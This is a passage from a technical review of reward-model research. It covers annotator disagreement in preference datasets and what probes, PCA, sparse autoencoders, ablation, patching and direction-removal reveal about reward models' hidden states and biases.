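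Giving a reward model more direct information about where people are likely to disagree may improve its predictions. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, report that reward models' predictions correlate only weakly with users' preferences when users disagree. They used synthetic judgments to estimate the likely disagreement on each pair, then used that estimate to set a margin in the training loss. This brought the predictions closer to users' aggregate preferences. Because the method adds an estimate of disagreement to the training signal, the improvement doesn't show whether an ordinary reward model learns to estimate disagreement without it.

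### What a split vote means

Zhang and colleagues treat most disagreements as differences of taste, but annotators can also disagree because they are careless or have no settled preference. A developer may want to preserve differences of taste, correct careless labels and discard answers that reflect no settled preference.

*RE-PO* (2025) treats disagreement as mostly noise. The method estimates how reliable each of MultiPref's 227 annotators is, updates those estimates during training, and gives less weight to annotators it rates as unreliable. Models trained this way did better than ordinary DPO models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model is the judge. That is a practical gain, but it does not show that the annotators given less weight were wrong. Someone with unusual tastes also disagrees with the others often, and if the judge's preferences match the majority's, a policy that ignores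 that person will score higher.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) compared MultiPref's two experts with its two crowdworkers on the 2,885 pairs where each group agreed internally. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of them. Chance could produce this rate without any difference between expert and popular taste. If all four annotators came from a single population in which, for each pair, 82% of people preferred the same response, the two groups would contradict each other on about 9% of such pairs, leaving ties aside. Jha also reports that the two experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs, so expertise hardly produces a common standard.

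Another of Jha's results fits badly with the idea that annotators share a standard and make random errors in applying it. If they did, they should disagree less when one response is much better than the other. Jha sorted the pairs by the difference in overall quality between the two models that wrote the responses. Experts and crowdworkers gave different majority labels on 48.1% of pairs in the most closely matched third and 51.4% in the least closely matched third. This evidence is suggestive at most, because a model's average quality is a weak guide to the quality of a single response, and the percentages depend on the rule for settling splits within each group of annotators.

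In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) take the more radical view that many annotators have no preference to report. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions about which they had no opinion, and gave different answers when asked again. They divide annotations into four types: genuine preferences, preferences constructed on the spot, errors caused by the task itself, and "non-attitudes", where there is no preference to measure.

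PRISM is a dataset in which people rate chatbot responses. The researchers found 683 cases in it where the same annotator had rated very similar material twice. In 136 of these, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100, and in 44 of those 136, the prompt, response and model were identical. One annotator rated the reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and one as a genuine preference that had not yet settled.

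Those proportions can't be generalized to all annotations, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent. The classification also depends partly on their view of what a person could reasonably have a preference about. The reversals themselves are harder to dismiss. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful prompts are, 16.7% of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points even though the two prompts meant the same thing. The less consistent annotators also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, so their inconsistency does not simply cancel out. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that such filtering improves reward models.

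Choosing between two responses is easier to do consistently than rating one out of 100, but a small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) suggests that people still often change their choices. Ten people compared responses to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, then judged the same 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called that response much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is tiny, and a change to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. Even so, 68% is no higher than the 72.6% agreement between different contractors in the InstructGPT project, though that was on a different task. A person who picks one response 80% of the time and the other 20% of the time would repeat a choice in 68% of cases, and two such people with identical tastes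 would disagree in 32%.

So some of the disagreements in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 probably come from annotators who would answer differently if asked again. We don't know how many, because preference datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same response by the same person. We can't work it out from Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy either, since people may disagree about length because they have lasting preferences for long or short answers, or because length is the most obvious thing to go by when they have no strong view.

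### What the margin cannot test

All the tests of reward models in this section use the score, and none looked at the hidden states. They show that a small margin is a poor sign of disagreement. Zhang and colleagues' reward models that output distributions, built on the same Llama model, detected contested pairs better than chance, so the failure can't be explained by saying that disagreement is impossible to predict from the text.

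## What has been read from reward models' hidden states

Anyone can study the hidden states of a reward model whose weights are public. Researchers have looked in these states for information about a response's harmfulness, correctness and humour, among other properties, and about which of two responses people preferred. None of the studies discussed here tried to recover how annotators had split, so they bear on that question only indirectly, by showing what information a disagreement probe could use.

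### Probes for six qualities

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark of six probing tasks that test which qualities of a response a reward model represents. The harmlessness task uses PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. The other five (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) use HelpSteer, a dataset of responses rated from 0 to 4 on each quality. For each task, the researchers freeze the reward model and train a linear classifier on h, the last-layer vector that the scalar head takes as input. They use about 10,000 to 15,000 responses for training and 1,000 for testing. The classifier chooses between two labels, such as "succinct" and "verbose", in the easier version and among three in the harder one.

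The table below gives accuracies on the easier version for two reward models and one baseline. URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B had the highest average of all the models tested.

| Quality | Commoner label's share of training data | RM-Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | URM-LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 53.1% | 54.5% | 80.4% | 87.5% |
| Helpfulness | 58.2% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 74.7% |
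| Correctness | 60.4% | 74.5% | 69.4% | 75.6% |
| Coherence | 68.2% | 72.5% | 67.0% | 72.6% |
| Complexity | 86.6% | 90.9% | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| Verbosity | 75.2% | 82.2% | 79.1% | 82.2% |

The clearest result is for harmlessness. The best probe, on the reward model GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, reached 90.9%, far above guessing and ten points above the result for the Llama model its developers started from. That gap does not cleanly measure what reward training adds, because the paper describes its baselines in one place as models without preference training and in another as models with it.

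The other five results are weaker than they look. Huo and colleagues do not report what a probe would score by always giving the commoner label, but their own figures suggest an answer. RM-Gemma-2B and a 3-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF come from different base models, yet their scores are within 0.2 points of each other on all six tasks. The likeliest explanation is that both probes nearly always give the commoner label. If so, always answering "succinct" scores 82.2% on verbosity, and no model in the benchmark does better. The best gains over RM-Gemma-2B are 0.3 points on complexity, 0.2 on coherence, 2.7 on correctness and 3.6 on helpfulness. (This leaves out UltraRM-13B, which has an implausible 90.9% for coherence. Its scores are nearly the same six numbers as RM-Gemma-2B's, apparently in the wrong columns.)

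The hidden states may still contain information about length. When one label is much more common than the other, a probe could rank verbose responses above succinct ones fairly well and still get its best accuracy by calling nearly everything succinct. AUROC would have detected such a ranking.

In the harder version, some models do badly on several qualities at once. RM-Mistral-7B scores 79.3% on harmlessness but 28.2% on correctness, 21.4% on coherence and 38.2% on complexity, and the 27-billion-parameter LDL-Reward-Gemma-2 has a similar profile. Huo and colleagues suggest that preference data may neglect some qualities, or that training methods may fail to balance them. The coherence probe, however, had probably settled on the middle label, "somewhat coherent", because its score almost exactly matches that label's share of the training data. Always answering "coherent" would score about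 73%. Each probe trains for a single pass, or roughly 80 to 115 updates, so a low score may come from a badly trained probe rather than missing information.

The researchers also checked whether probe accuracy predicts anything useful. They trained ten reward models, using two Llama models and five amounts of data between 50,000 and 400,000 comparisons, and then used each one to train the same policy with PPO. For every quality, probe accuracy had a correlation above 0.8 with how often the trained policy beat its starting point. The correlation between average accuracy and the overall win rate was 0.89, against 0.78 for RM-Bench and 0.34 for RewardBench, two benchmarks that test how well a reward model ranks pairs. Ten models are too few to separate 0.89 from 0.78. They also differ mainly in size and amount of data, and more data would probably improve both the probes and the policies even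 if neither affected the other. (Huo and colleagues go on to use distances between hidden states as a measure of confidence in a reward.)

The last layer gave the best results in both models for which they compared layers. This weakly suggests that reward training leaves more than the score in the last layer. But a reward model trained on safety data should give harmful responses low scores, so a probe might detect harm from the score alone. To rule this out, they would have needed to compare each probe with one given only the score.

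### Splitting preferences into directions

A probe needs labels for whatever it is meant to find. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, try to find several kinds of preference without such labels, using nothing but ordinary comparisons. Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to find the directions in which data vary most. Their procedure is:

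1. Run a frozen model over 550,000 comparisons and record the hidden states of the chosen response, h_c, and the rejected one, h_r.
2. Compute the difference z = h_c − h_r for each pair, and centre the differences so that their mean is zero.
3. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which is the average of zzᵀ over all pairs.
4. Find the eigenvectors of Σ and sort them by how much of the variation each accounts for.
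5. Use each eigenvector w_i as a new scalar head, which scores a response as w_i · h. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so −w_i is a candidate too.

A model whose hidden state has 2,048 entries yields 2,048 heads, and the researchers keep the first 100. To adapt to a new user, they compute each head's Bradley-Terry loss L_i on a few of that user's comparisons and combine the heads with weights proportional to e^(−L_i).

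Luo and colleagues justify the method by arguing that preference training and PCA approximately pick out the same directions. The argument fails because of a sign. For small margins, log σ(m) ≈ −log 2 + m/2 − m²/8. With m = w · z, the average over all pairs is

−log 2 + (w · μ)/2 − (wᵀΣw)/8,

where μ is the mean of z. Only the middle term rewards a head for ranking the chosen response higher, and centring the data sets it to zero. The last term favours small margins, so among heads of equal length the best is the direction of *least* variation, whereas PCA starts with the direction of most. The published derivation leaves the sign of a constant open, and that constant is −1/4. The method could still work in practice, but its success has to rest on the experiments.

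PCA also makes almost no use of the votes. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses turns z into −z, and (−z)(−z)ᵀ is the same matrix as zzᵀ. The labels affect the components only through the mean that step 2 subtracts. If the data include all four votes on the necklace pair, a three-to-one split for the long answer adds the same amount to the average of zzᵀ as a unanimous vote for it. The components therefore describe how the paired responses differ, but contain almost no information about whether people agreed on which was better.

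The experiments show that the scalar head does not use some useful information. Luo and colleagues tested the 100 PCA heads on five categories from the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) benchmark, including humour, scientific rigour and user-friendliness. As a baseline, they trained an ordinary single head on the same frozen Gemma reward model and the same comparisons. The baseline got 50.6% of the user-friendliness pairs right, which is about chance, and 69.0% of the humour pairs. The best PCA head for each category got 79.8% and 96.4%.

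Picking the best of 100 heads on the test examples inflates the result. With about 85 examples and a free choice of sign, the best of 100 random heads would score around 65%. The observed figures are well above that, so selection explains only part of them.

The adaptation test avoids this problem because the researchers chose the weights from five labelled examples and repeated the draw 20 times. Average accuracy over the five categories was 71.4% for the single head and 90.0% for the weighted PCA heads. Weighted heads pointing in random directions scored 84.8% or 77.1%, depending on how the directions were drawn. So up to 72% of the gain over the single head came from having many different readings of h and a few examples to choose between them, rather than from PCA. Random heads helped less on a larger reward model built from Llama, where they scored 82.3% and 87.5%, compared with 84.4%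 for the single head and 93.1% for the PCA heads.

The success of the random heads may be the more encouraging result for a disagreement probe. It suggests that information about what makes a response friendly or funny is spread widely through the hidden state, and that a single scalar head leaves much of it unused.

The study does not show that the components correspond to groups of people. The comparisons used a mixture of human and GPT-generated labels, and the researchers did not use information about who made each judgment. They matched the components to benchmark categories, not to annotators, and did not examine each head by hand. The closest evidence of a conflict between readers is that the weights needed for scientific rigour had a correlation of −0.35 with those for narrative and storytelling, so a head that suits one tends to suit the other badly. Readers who care about rigour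 could well disagree with readers who care about narrative, but the study did not identify or compare such readers.

### Sparse features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that gives a finer breakdown of a hidden state by rewriting it as a combination of a few "features" from a long learned list. An encoder computes how active each feature is and sets all but the K strongest to zero, and a decoder approximates the original vector from the remaining features. Because only a few features can be active at once, each often responds to one recognisable kind of text. Researchers then read the passages that activate a feature and name it, or ask a language model to do so.

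Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, applied the method to reward models that they had trained from small Llama models on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They read the hidden states three-quarters of the way through the network and learned 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. To find those related to safety, they added up each feature's activity over all the chosen responses, a⁺, and all the rejected ones, a⁻, and computed

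s = (a⁺ − a⁻) / (a⁺ + a⁻ + C),

where C is a constant that keeps rarely active features from getting extreme values. They then asked GPT-4o to rate the features with the largest positive or negative s for relevance to safety, and kept the 32 that got the top rating.

GPT-4o's ratings clustered near the maximum for 100 features with large s and were spread out for a baseline of 100 random features. In a separate check on 500 random features, human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o more than 80% of the time. The feature names still need some caution. GPT-4o described the top-ranked feature as harmful, explicit or discriminatory content, but its s is +0.59, which by the formula means it was more active in the *chosen* responses. It may respond to safe answers that discuss a harmful request.

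SAFER finds features on which annotators mostly agree, so its ranking would also tend to discard the features that matter most for disagreement. For example, a feature might be active in long answers, in a dataset where annotators pick the longer answer half the time. Its activity is then about the same in chosen and rejected responses, so s is close to zero and the ranking drops the feature before anyone looks at it.

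*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), from an overlapping team, introduces SARM, which builds the autoencoder into the reward model. The team trained an autoencoder on the middle layer of a Llama model, removed all the later layers, and attached a scalar head to the features. The score is a weighted sum of feature activities, so each feature's contribution is visible. A feature for calculations and programming has a weight of +0.00080, and one for unethical or dangerous advice has a weight of −0.00088. GPT-4o also named these features, and some of the names are loose. For example, one passage listed under "ethical considerations" is only a polite offer to answer more questions.

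SARM's largest version scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, a test of how well reward models pick the better response, against 71.8 for a conventional reward model nearly twice its size. Replacing the trained encoder with a random one lowered the score to 68.4, so the learned features help, but much of the performance does not depend on them. The choice of layer mattered more. In a 28-layer model, the score was 36.2 when reading from layer 7, 53.6 from layer 10, 62.5 from layer 14 and 64.2 from layer 21. Most of the information the head uses is therefore available by the middle of the network, so the middle layers are also worth probing for disagreement.

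But SARM is a new kind of reward model, so we can't infer from its features what an existing one contains. Like SAFER's ranking, a list of SARM's most heavily weighted features would also miss features that some readers like and others dislike, since these should get weights near zero. Neither study compared feature activity on contested and uncontested pairs.

### What remains of the base model

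Christian and colleagues found that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ in their values. They measured only outputs, but the finding bears on the hidden states too. To trace the differences back to the underlying language models, they treated one language model as if reward training had turned it into the other. The implied reward for a word then depends on log(q/p), where p and q are the probabilities that the two models give it. This log ratio can be very large for words that neither model would use, so they multiplied it by the average of p and q.

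They applied this to the step from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model, with a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Of more than 85,000 tokens, "Freedom" ranked first and "Love" second from last, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families. The pretrained versions of the smaller pair, before any instruction tuning, showed the same preference for words about achievement or relationships.

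A difference that exists before reward training thus reappears in the scores afterwards. It must pass through the hidden state, because the scalar head has no other input. The study doesn't show where in the network the difference is represented or whether a probe could isolate it. Christian and colleagues say that finding this out would require tools for examining the model's internals.

Christian and colleagues also noticed that the gap was very large in a pair of reward models that other developers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Those developers had used a penalty that keeps the hidden states useful for generating text. The penalty may also have preserved the base models' values, but Christian and colleagues did not test it separately.

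In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used probes to test a related penalty. They study weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels produced by a smaller one, as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Their method, ANCHOR, penalises the squared distance between the trained model's last-layer hidden states and those of the original language model. They trained reward models from Llama-3.1-8B on HelpSteer3, a newer preference dataset, with and without the penalty. They froze these models and trained the same kind of linear probe on each model's hidden states to predict which response was marked as preferred in the dataset's own labels.

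The table shows how many percentage points ANCHOR added to the accuracy of the probe and of the reward model's own score, compared with ordinary weak-to-strong training. Neither the probe nor the reward model had trained on the last two datasets.

| Test data | Gain for the probe | Gain for the score |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 4.9 | 6.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.9 | 3.1 |

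Ordinary training seems to have made some information about preferences harder to read from the hidden states, and a penalty that held the model closer to the original kept that information accessible. On HelpSteer3, the probe improved more than the score did, which suggests that the scalar head used only part of the information the penalty had preserved. The strongest penalty kept the hidden states closest to the original but gave less accurate scores than a weaker one.

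Le and colleagues note that their probe captures only overall preference and does not separate factors such as refusal and verbosity. They also labeled each pair with a single preferred response, although HelpSteer3 collects judgments from several annotators. They could have used the annotators' individual votes as labels to predict disagreement from the same frozen hidden states.

### From qualities to disagreement

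A hidden state can encode both correctness and verbosity without encoding the conflict between them. Suppose one kind of reader values a response at c + v, where c is correctness and v is verbosity, and another kind values it at c − v. They disagree about a pair exactly when the two responses differ more in verbosity than in correctness. A probe with access to both qualities could learn this rule from examples and flag contested pairs perfectly, even if the hidden state doesn't encode the conflict itself.

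Now suppose that all readers are of the first kind. A frozen reward model computes the same hidden states for the same responses, but nobody disagrees. In both cases, the hidden states encode features of the responses that readers could disagree about. Whether they do disagree depends on the readers, and the reward model can reflect that only if it learned something about them, either from the votes or from the human writing used in pretraining.

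A probe that predicted annotator splits might be combining qualities in a way that the reward model itself never did. This would matter to someone who wants to know whether the reward model encoded the disagreement. A developer who only wants to flag doubtful rewards could still use the probe, provided that the new annotators resemble those whose votes trained it.

The evidence that hidden states encode the qualities annotators disagree about is also uneven. MRMBench's strongest result is for harmlessness, but safety caused disagreement much less often than verbosity in the contested pairs that Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted by hand. On verbosity, no MRMBench probe scored higher than what appears to be the baseline for always answering "succinct".

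## Experiments that alter the inside of a reward model

A hidden state can contain information that a probe can read but the reward model never uses. To learn whether the score depends on some part of the network, researchers alter that part and check whether the score changes. In ablation, they set chosen activations to zero or to their average, or delete a direction from the hidden state. In patching, they copy activations from one run of a model into another, or from one model into another. If copying a neuron's activation from a good answer's run into a bad answer's run raises the bad answer's score, that neuron carries information the score depends on.

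Patching does not establish causal claims definitively, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a way to do so. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists several ways patching can mislead. The copied activations may carry several correlated variables, the altered hidden state may be unlike any the network normally produces, and more than one circuit may produce the same behaviour. Good evidence therefore combines several interventions and holds up on new examples.

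### Two labelling instructions in one model

Tanwar and Atanasova used both methods to study how reward models handle conflicting labels. They trained on HH-RLHF, which mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They trained a helpful reward model, a harmless one and a mixed one from each of six small language models (three sizes of GPT-2 and three of SmolLM2, the largest with 1.7 billion parameters). Repeating this with three random seeds gave 54 reward models.

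The helpful and harmless models often give opposite answers. When the right choice is to refuse an offensive request, the harmless models choose correctly 99% of the time and the helpful models 19%. When the right choice is to answer an innocent question that contains alarming words, the harmless models choose correctly 6% of the time and the helpful models 91%. The mixed models fall in between, at 87% on the offensive requests and 64% on the innocent questions.

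The researchers measure what mixing loses with retention, the share of test items the mixed model gets right among those that at least one single-objective model gets right. Retention averaged 0.567 on helpfulness tasks and 0.623 on harmlessness tasks, which they read as a sign of interference. But when two single-objective models give opposite answers to a two-way choice, one of them must be right. Nearly every test item then counts toward retention, which brings it close to the mixed model's plain accuracy of 50.5% on helpfulness tasks and 61.0% on harmlessness tasks.

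Accuracy on held-out HH-RLHF comparisons is more informative. The mixed SmolLM2 model with 135 million parameters scored about 6 points lower than the single-objective models did on their own parts of the data. The gap was about 4 points at 360 million parameters and 1 point at 1.7 billion. GPT-2 shows no such trend, but the SmolLM2 results suggest some of the tension between objectives comes from a lack of capacity. A more capable model may be better at inferring from the prompt which instruction applied. The mixed models also gave scores closer to zero than the single-objective models, even on pairs they ranked correctly, as expected when labels conflict.

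To find the neurons behind each objective, Tanwar and Atanasova averaged every neuron's activation over the data for that objective and took the top 10%. They call these neurons objective-specific, but the method only finds neurons that are very active. A neuron that responds strongly to any English text would be in the top 10% for both objectives.

Setting the harmless models' listed neurons to zero lowered the models' accuracy on harmlessness tasks by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Doing the same to the helpful models lowered their accuracy on helpfulness tasks by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. The researchers conclude that each group of neurons supports its own objective and inhibits the other.

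General damage from ablation would explain much of this pattern. Before ablation, the helpful models score 0.2% on refusing dangerous requests, far below the 50% they would get by guessing, so anything that makes their scores noisier will raise that figure. Across RewardBench's 17 two-way tasks and the two kinds of single-objective model, ablation moved 33 of the 34 average accuracies closer to 50%. The paper also reports that scores bunched up around zero afterwards, which fits the same explanation.

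GPT-2 Large hardly changed under ablation. The results also depend on how the ablation is done. When the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros, accuracy on HH-RLHF ranged from 7% to 79% across models, so they used zeros throughout for stability.

About half of the neurons on the two lists appear on both, compared with 30% for random lists with the same number of neurons in each layer. The researchers put these shared neurons at under 5% of the total, but two lists that each contain 10% of the neurons, with the overlap they report, would share nearly 7%. The random lists are a weak comparison because the helpful and harmless models start from the same language model. Neurons that were already very active in that model would probably appear on both lists, whatever the objectives.

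The shared neurons are important to the mixed models' performance, though. Setting them to zero lowered scores by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 on helpfulness tasks, while removing the neurons on only one list never lowered scores by more than 1.2 points.

To test the conflict more directly, the researchers patched the shared neurons' activations from a helpful model into the mixed one, and separately did the same from a harmless model. They scored each task +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they moved it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

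| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.500 | −0.039 |
| Random comparison for shared | 0.375 | 0.088 |

If every patch had some effect, −0.500 would mean that the two patches pushed in opposite directions three times out of four. This suggests that on safety questions, the same neurons carry different content in the helpful and harmless models, and that the mixed model's output depends on them. On helpfulness tasks, the value of −0.039 means that the directions agreed about half the time, so there is little sign of conflict. The measure ignores the size of each effect.

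This is a conflict between two labelling instructions. An annotator judging helpfulness and one judging harmlessness may choose different responses even if they have identical tastes. HH-RLHF has only one label per comparison, so the study could not examine disagreement between annotators following the same instruction. The models are also much smaller than the 8-billion-parameter ones that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested on contested pairs.

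### When contributions are not causes

Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents a software library for studying larger reward models. It uses the fact that each layer of the network adds the outputs of two components, an attention block and a feed-forward block (MLP), to a running total. The final total is h. Leaving aside a normalisation step, the score therefore splits into one term per component:

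r = w · e + Σ_ℓ (w · a_ℓ + w · m_ℓ) + b,

where e is the initial encoding of the text, and a_ℓ and m_ℓ are the attention and MLP outputs at layer ℓ. Each term is that component's attribution, or direct contribution to the score. Computing it requires no intervention.

Nadaf compared attributions with patching effects in two public reward models, Skywork (the 8-billion-parameter version) and ArmoRM, each with 64 components. Each patch copied one component's output from the run on the rejected response into the run on the preferred response. If attributions measured causal importance, the two rankings of components would agree. The average rank correlation was −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM.

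On one Skywork pair, the last three MLPs had the largest attributions (5.6, 1.9 and 0.9 units of reward), but patching had the largest effects at the first MLP (30.3), the second MLP (11.5) and the first attention block (6.1). Nadaf explains that other components can compensate for a change in a late layer, while nothing downstream can compensate for a change in an early one.

The patching method may also be a cause. The two responses contain different words, and the patch copies activations position by position, so patching the first layer partly replaces one text with another. The average margin on helpfulness pairs was only 6.4, so an effect of 30.3 seems more likely to come from garbled input than from a component that represents the preference. The experiment also used only six pairs, one for each of three qualities in each of two models. That is too few to establish that the correlation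 is generally negative, but it is enough to show that a component's contribution can be a poor guide to the effect of changing it.

The library also measures conflict between reward terms, such as safety and verbosity. For each term, it averages the difference in hidden state between the better and worse responses and scales the result to length 1. It then takes the cosine between each pair of vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The library counts a cosine above 0.5 as alignment and one below −0.3 as conflict. For helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, the cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so neither model showed a conflict.

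Annotators may still have disagreed about length, because opposite preferences would largely cancel out in the average, as in SAFER's ranking of features. The measure can detect a conflict between two qualities only if people broadly agree on what counts as better for each.

Even for that purpose, the directions may be unreliable. Using the same averaging method, Nadaf found that the directions for confidence and hedging had cosines of 0.261 and 0.245 with Skywork's w. Those concepts are near opposites, so one would expect the cosines to have opposite signs. The examples for the two concepts probably had something else in common, such as being better written, and a similar overlap could inflate the cosines between the four qualities.

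The axis w is the right one for explaining a reward model's score, but not for finding information that the score leaves out. Nadaf nevertheless treats it as the natural axis for every interpretability question about a reward model. For example, one tool in the library flags patches that produce unusual hidden states and labels them "harmless" if the score barely changes. Such changes are presumed to lie in directions that the head ignores, but those directions could contain information about annotator disagreement.

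### Removing a direction

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edit the hidden state itself to correct biases in trained reward models. To find a length direction, for instance, they take concise correct answers to school maths problems and longer rewrites of the same answers. They average the hidden states of each group and scale the difference between the two averages to length 1. Call this direction p. They then remove it from every hidden state:

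h′ = h − (p · h)p.

This is null-space projection. The new score is

r′ = w · h − (w · p)(p · h) + b.

The edit changes the score only if the head's weights w have a component along p (w · p ≠ 0). It is equivalent to replacing w with w − (w · p)p.

The table below shows how often each of five reward models preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer was concise and when it was verbose. The AUROC column shows how well a linear classifier could tell verbose answers from concise ones using the unedited hidden states.

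| Reward model | AUROC for length | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.837 | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.996 | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.999 | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 1.000 | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.000 | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five models, had been rewarding length and could not distinguish correct answers without that cue. The newer models penalised length and often scored a shorter wrong answer above a longer correct one. The edit removed most of that penalty in three of them.

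A classifier can predict answer length almost perfectly from the hidden states of both AllenAI-Llama-8B and Skywork-Llama-8B. But removing the length direction raised accuracy on verbose answers by 19 points in one model and by a statistically insignificant 2 points in the other, a difference that probing alone would not have revealed.

The AUROC values also show that the last layer can encode length, at least when one answer is nearly three times as long as the other. MRMBench had left this question open because no probe there seemed to beat the baseline on verbosity.

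Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and removing the direction for uncertainty nearly eliminated this drop. Position bias, a tendency to favour answers at certain places in a list, was harder to remove. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four positions fell from 27.7 to 4.3 points in DeBERTa but stayed at about 7.6 in Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing all three kinds of direction together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

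Fein and colleagues could not fix sycophancy, the tendency to favour responses that agree with the user, because removing a direction for agreement also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one set of tasks, Skywork-Qwen-8B favoured a user's wrong answer 36.5% of the time before the edit and 16.0% afterwards. But when the model had been wrong and the user was right, the rate at which it switched to the user's answer also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. Linear classifiers did not reliably separate good agreement from bad either, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.77.

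They put style bias in the same hard-to-fix category. With this bias, rewards vary with how closely a response resembles a particular language model's writing. The evidence that style bias is hard to fix is weaker. Classifiers detected style with AUROCs of 0.66–0.85, which fell to 0.53–0.62 after one direction was removed. For position, AUROCs fell from 0.64–0.94 to about 0.52, so the two biases do not look very different by this measure.

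Other researchers edit different parts of the hidden state. *SteerRM* (2026), for example, suppresses sparse features related to formatting without retraining the reward model. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes that earlier editing methods are limited because they apply a fixed correction to a bias specified in advance. Researchers can easily make examples of long and short answers, but to find a direction for annotator disagreement, they would need examples on which they already know how people split.

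An edit that works on a fixed set of responses may also behave differently once a policy is trained against the edited model. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with a penalty on length. Its responses became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. The researchers prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a bias was removed or replaced by another. Fein and colleagues went somewhat further than such a test by using their edited models to choose the best of 64 maths solutions. Average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa.

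### A signal that the score never uses

Suppose a probe finds a direction p that predicts how much readers will differ over a response, and p is at right angles to w. Then w · p = 0, so removing p doesn't change any score. In the earlier toy model, where the head ignores the second entry, setting that entry to zero turns (2, 5) into (2, 0). The score is still 2, but a probe can no longer detect the disagreement. An ablation experiment that measured only the score would find no effect, even though it had erased all the information about disagreement.

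A direction estimated from real data will rarely be exactly perpendicular to w. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 1/64 in size, so removing almost any direction will change the scores a little. Researchers would have to compare this change with the change from removing random directions.

Ablation could be more informative in the middle layers of the network. If a reward model uses a disagreement signal to narrow its margins on contested pairs, removing that signal before the final layers should widen those margins more than the margins on clear-cut pairs. The effect may be small, since Zhang and colleagues' reward models gave contested pairs margins about as wide as those for many pairs that annotators agreed on.

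If removing a direction learned from contested pairs changes the scores, this does not prove that the reward model uses information about disagreement. Annotators often disagree about length, so the direction might partly represent length, and removing it could change the scores because they depend on length.

A developer who only wants to flag doubtful rewards can ignore this question, because a detector would read the signal directly from the hidden state.

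## What a direct test with probes would need

No published study appears to have trained a probe on a frozen scalar reward model to predict whether annotators disagree. In the closest work, researchers used probes on ordinary language models to study uncertainty and conflicts between moral principles.

### Probes for uncertainty in ordinary language models

A language model's uncertainty about the next word can have different causes. After "Vänern is the largest lake in", only one continuation is right, so a model that gives several continuations similar probabilities lacks knowledge. After "Vänern is", many continuations are natural, and more knowledge would not narrow them down. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested whether hidden states distinguish the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, from the second,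 called aleatoric.

They could not observe the true probabilities of words, so they used a larger model as a stand-in. When a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters was unsure of a word and one with 30 or 65 billion was nearly certain, they labelled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. When the large model was about as unsure as the small one, they labelled it aleatoric. They then trained linear probes to predict the label from the small model's hidden states alone.

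The probes reached AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.94. A probe could do well on this task just by detecting the small model's uncertainty, since the two models tend to be uncertain about the same words. The researchers therefore kept only words on which the small model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its predictions are, was between 2 and 3 bits. Within that band, the best rule based on the small model's entropy had an AUROC of 0.54. Probes trained on Wikipedia also worked on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.88.

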